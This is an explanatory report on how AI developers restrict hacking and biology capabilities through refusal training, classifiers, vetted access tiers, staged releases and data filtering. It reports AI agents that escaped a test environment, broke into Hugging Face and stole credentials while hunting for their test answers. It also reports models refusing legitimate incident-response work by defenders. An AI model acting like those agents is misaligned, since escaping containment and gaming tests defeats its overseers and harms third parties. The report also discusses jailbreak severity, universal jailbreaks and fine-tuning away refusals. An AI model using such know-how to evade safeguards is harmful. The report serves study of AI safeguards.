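Most developers leave the knowledge in the model and train it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives unusually clear figures on how well this works. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced hacking help, such as combining several software flaws into one attack, and counted how many each version of its models completed. Daybreak is the company's programme for vetted security workers, and it has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red.

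| Version | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | Ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red, earlier model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

With the outer filters removed, the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model still stopped 98% of these requests, about as many as with the filters on. But the test seems to have used plain requests, and an attacker would try to disguise theirs.

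The last row shows that such training removes little of a model's ability. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, partly to refuse fewer requests and partly to improve certain skills. Sol still did better than the specialised model on two of the four hacking tests OpenAI describes. Sol evidently had much of the ability already and had learned to refuse requests to use it.

### Fable 5's classifiers

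The classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 are separate from the model, so Anthropic can retrain them without changing the model and turn them off for chosen customers. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, use Mythos 5, a version of the same model with the cybersecurity classifiers turned off. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity.

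Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with the classifiers on, although nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in that test. The company also reported that an outside partner sent the model harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that it complied with none. Those were single requests, however, and an attacker can spread the work over a long conversation. The British government's AI Security Institute had only a short time with the system but made progress towards a jailbreak that would work broadly.

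According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company's classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation and decides whether to release it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours (counted in A100s, an older Nvidia chip), or about 80 years on a single chip, for automated searches for broad jailbreaks.

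### How much a jailbreak opens up

Classifiers have to block some requests and allow others that differ only slightly. Anthropic deliberately makes Fable 5's classifiers too strict, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin affects how serious a jailbreak is. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but is within the margin, so the answer is unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of dangerous help at once, which makes it the most valuable to an attacker.

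Anthropic described the Amazon finding behind the June export directive as minor. In one case, Fable 5 identified a flaw and also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it, but Anthropic said all eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts routine programming more often.

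Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. A shared scale might have helped settle the June dispute.

No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30, after thousands of hours of attempts, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. It therefore uses several layers of protection: it trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers that block many of those the model would have answered, and has staff look for patterns of misuse afterwards.

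The monitoring matters because a jailbreak takes much longer to find than to reuse. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If it then works for 1,000 attacks, the attacker has spent one hour of searching per attack. If the provider notices and blocks it after ten, the attacker has spent 100 hours per attack and has to start again. Monitoring can't undo those ten attacks, so this reasoning applies better to ordinary cybercrime than to biological weapons, where even one successful attack may be unacceptable.

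Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously have nothing stored. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which presumably makes slow, spread-out misuse by those customers harder to detect.

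### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. In August it reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). If the value lost also fell by 85% and the harm prevented stayed the same, Anderljung and Hazell's ratio of harm prevented to value lost would be almost seven times as high.

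It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the safeguards still prevent as much harm. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests than before, but Anthropic says this is partly because it now allows users to ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The drop therefore reflects a change in what counts as dangerous as well as better detection.

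At launch Anthropic also announced a safeguard that, unlike the others, works without notifying users. It would make Fable 5 less effective when someone uses it to develop competing models, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first silent intervention of this kind that the company had announced. Not telling users when a safeguard is active makes it harder to probe, but a customer affected by mistake may trust a worse answer instead of complaining.

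### Versions for vetted users

The most direct way to reduce the burden on honest experts is to verify who they are and give them a less restricted version. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and soon added tiers for people who prove they work in security. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels in place by May. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model to analyse malicious software or check that a repair worked. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on their own or their clients' systems.

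OpenAI illustrates the difference between its access tiers with a known flaw in a popular web framework. The ordinary model refused to write code that exploits the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the code and prepared to run it against the site, although nothing in the request proved that the user had permission to attack it. At the highest tier, the restriction therefore depends much more on having vetted the user correctly than on judging the request.

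Limiting an ability to approved users can fail if someone steals an approved account, or if an approved user abuses the ability or passes the answers on. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and has members sign legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual members of Daybreak to log in with a hardware security key. The number of people to watch grows as a programme succeeds. In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

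But a small programme leaves out most defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models often refused requests from many of them. OpenAI responded partly by letting companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its less restricted models into products for their customers. A hospital without security researchers could benefit from these products without joining Daybreak, though OpenAI would rely on the vendor to control what the hospital can do with the model.

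### A preview for the government

In a staged release, a developer lets a small group try a model before making it available to everyone else. Strictly, this restricts who may run the model, but developers use it to test whether their capability restrictions work. OpenAI has staged releases since GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-5.6, in June 2026, was the first it staged at the US government's request.

About 20 companies got early access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI also said that this process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. It agreed to the process in the hope of a broad release within weeks.

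The executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners with the government. The order expressly creates no authority to require a licence for releasing a model. OpenAI's preview began only 24 days after the order, so the government was asking for a staged release before the framework was due.

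In the RUSI analysis *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel objects to how companies and the government draw these lines. She asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. The American threshold is classified, whereas the EU's AI Office demands access to models under powers set out in published law. She also doubts that the scheme is truly voluntary, given the export directive.

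Anderljung and Hazell point out that people can evade a detection method more easily if they know how it works. That is a good reason to keep the tests and the classifiers' triggers confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules on who qualifies as a trusted partner. OpenAI has published the purpose of each of its tiers and some of the conditions, but a rejected applicant would also need to know the standard for approval and have a way to appeal.

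### What remains after a download

Classifiers, vetting and monitoring only work if a provider operates them, so they don't restrict someone who runs a downloaded model. Trained refusals are part of the downloaded model, but further training can weaken them. OpenAI deliberately weakened refusals this way in GPT-5.6-Cyber.

In July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found that it seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. If open-weight developers keep that pace, withholding an ability from a hosted model gives defenders a head start of months.

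Filtering the training data is the most promising method for open-weight models, because further training can't simply uncover knowledge the model never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

The attack still needed little compute by the standards of a well-funded group. At six operations per weight for each token, training a 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. Assembling the right text may be harder for an attacker than the training. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many weights as the models tested, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge.

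Researchers have also tried to design models that resist harmful fine-tuning altogether. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave this approach their lowest readiness rating. They gave their highest to limiting open release and to giving only selected users controlled access. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights but withhold a dangerous ability therefore has one partly tested method. It has to be applied before training starts, and it probably works better for biology than for hacking.

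### When safeguards stopped the defenders

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. They stole credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. To work out what had happened, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

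Hugging Face didn't yet know who was behind the attack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the agents turned out to be running on OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests. OpenAI (2026) has since brought in outside researchers to assess the models' behaviour. Safeguards against misuse by customers were irrelevant to the attack, since no customer was involved, but they hindered the response.

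Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. The company was milder in its disclosure, saying that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers have reason to be wary of anyone who claims to be responding to an attack. Soni and Singh report that in other recent breaches, attackers got models to help by pretending to do legitimate defence work.

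Vetting in advance would solve part of this problem, because a company under attack has no time to apply. OpenAI lists incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two tiers. That tier's 2.0% completion rate doesn't show whether it would have worked for Hugging Face, because reading the records of an attack is a different task from planning one. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. Defenders who do this also avoid sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside provider, as they would with a vetted account.

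### How much would a novice gain?

Restrictions on biology rest on the assumption that a model would help someone cause harm they couldn't otherwise cause. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this assumption in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on a series of tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

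Only about nine people in all finished the set, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

The trial is a reason to doubt that a high score on a written biology test by itself shows that a model is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about Fable 5, because Fable 5 is about a year newer than the models in the trial and because Anthropic says it is worried about well-resourced groups doing advanced research, who already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked.

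If a lack of practical skill and materials holds most people back, controlling materials may protect the public better than filtering a model's answers. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies that synthesise chemicals to order should screen for dangerous ones, and they think such measures probably matter even more than restricting the models. Screening is also harder to evade by downloading a model, because the buyer still needs the supplier to send the goods.
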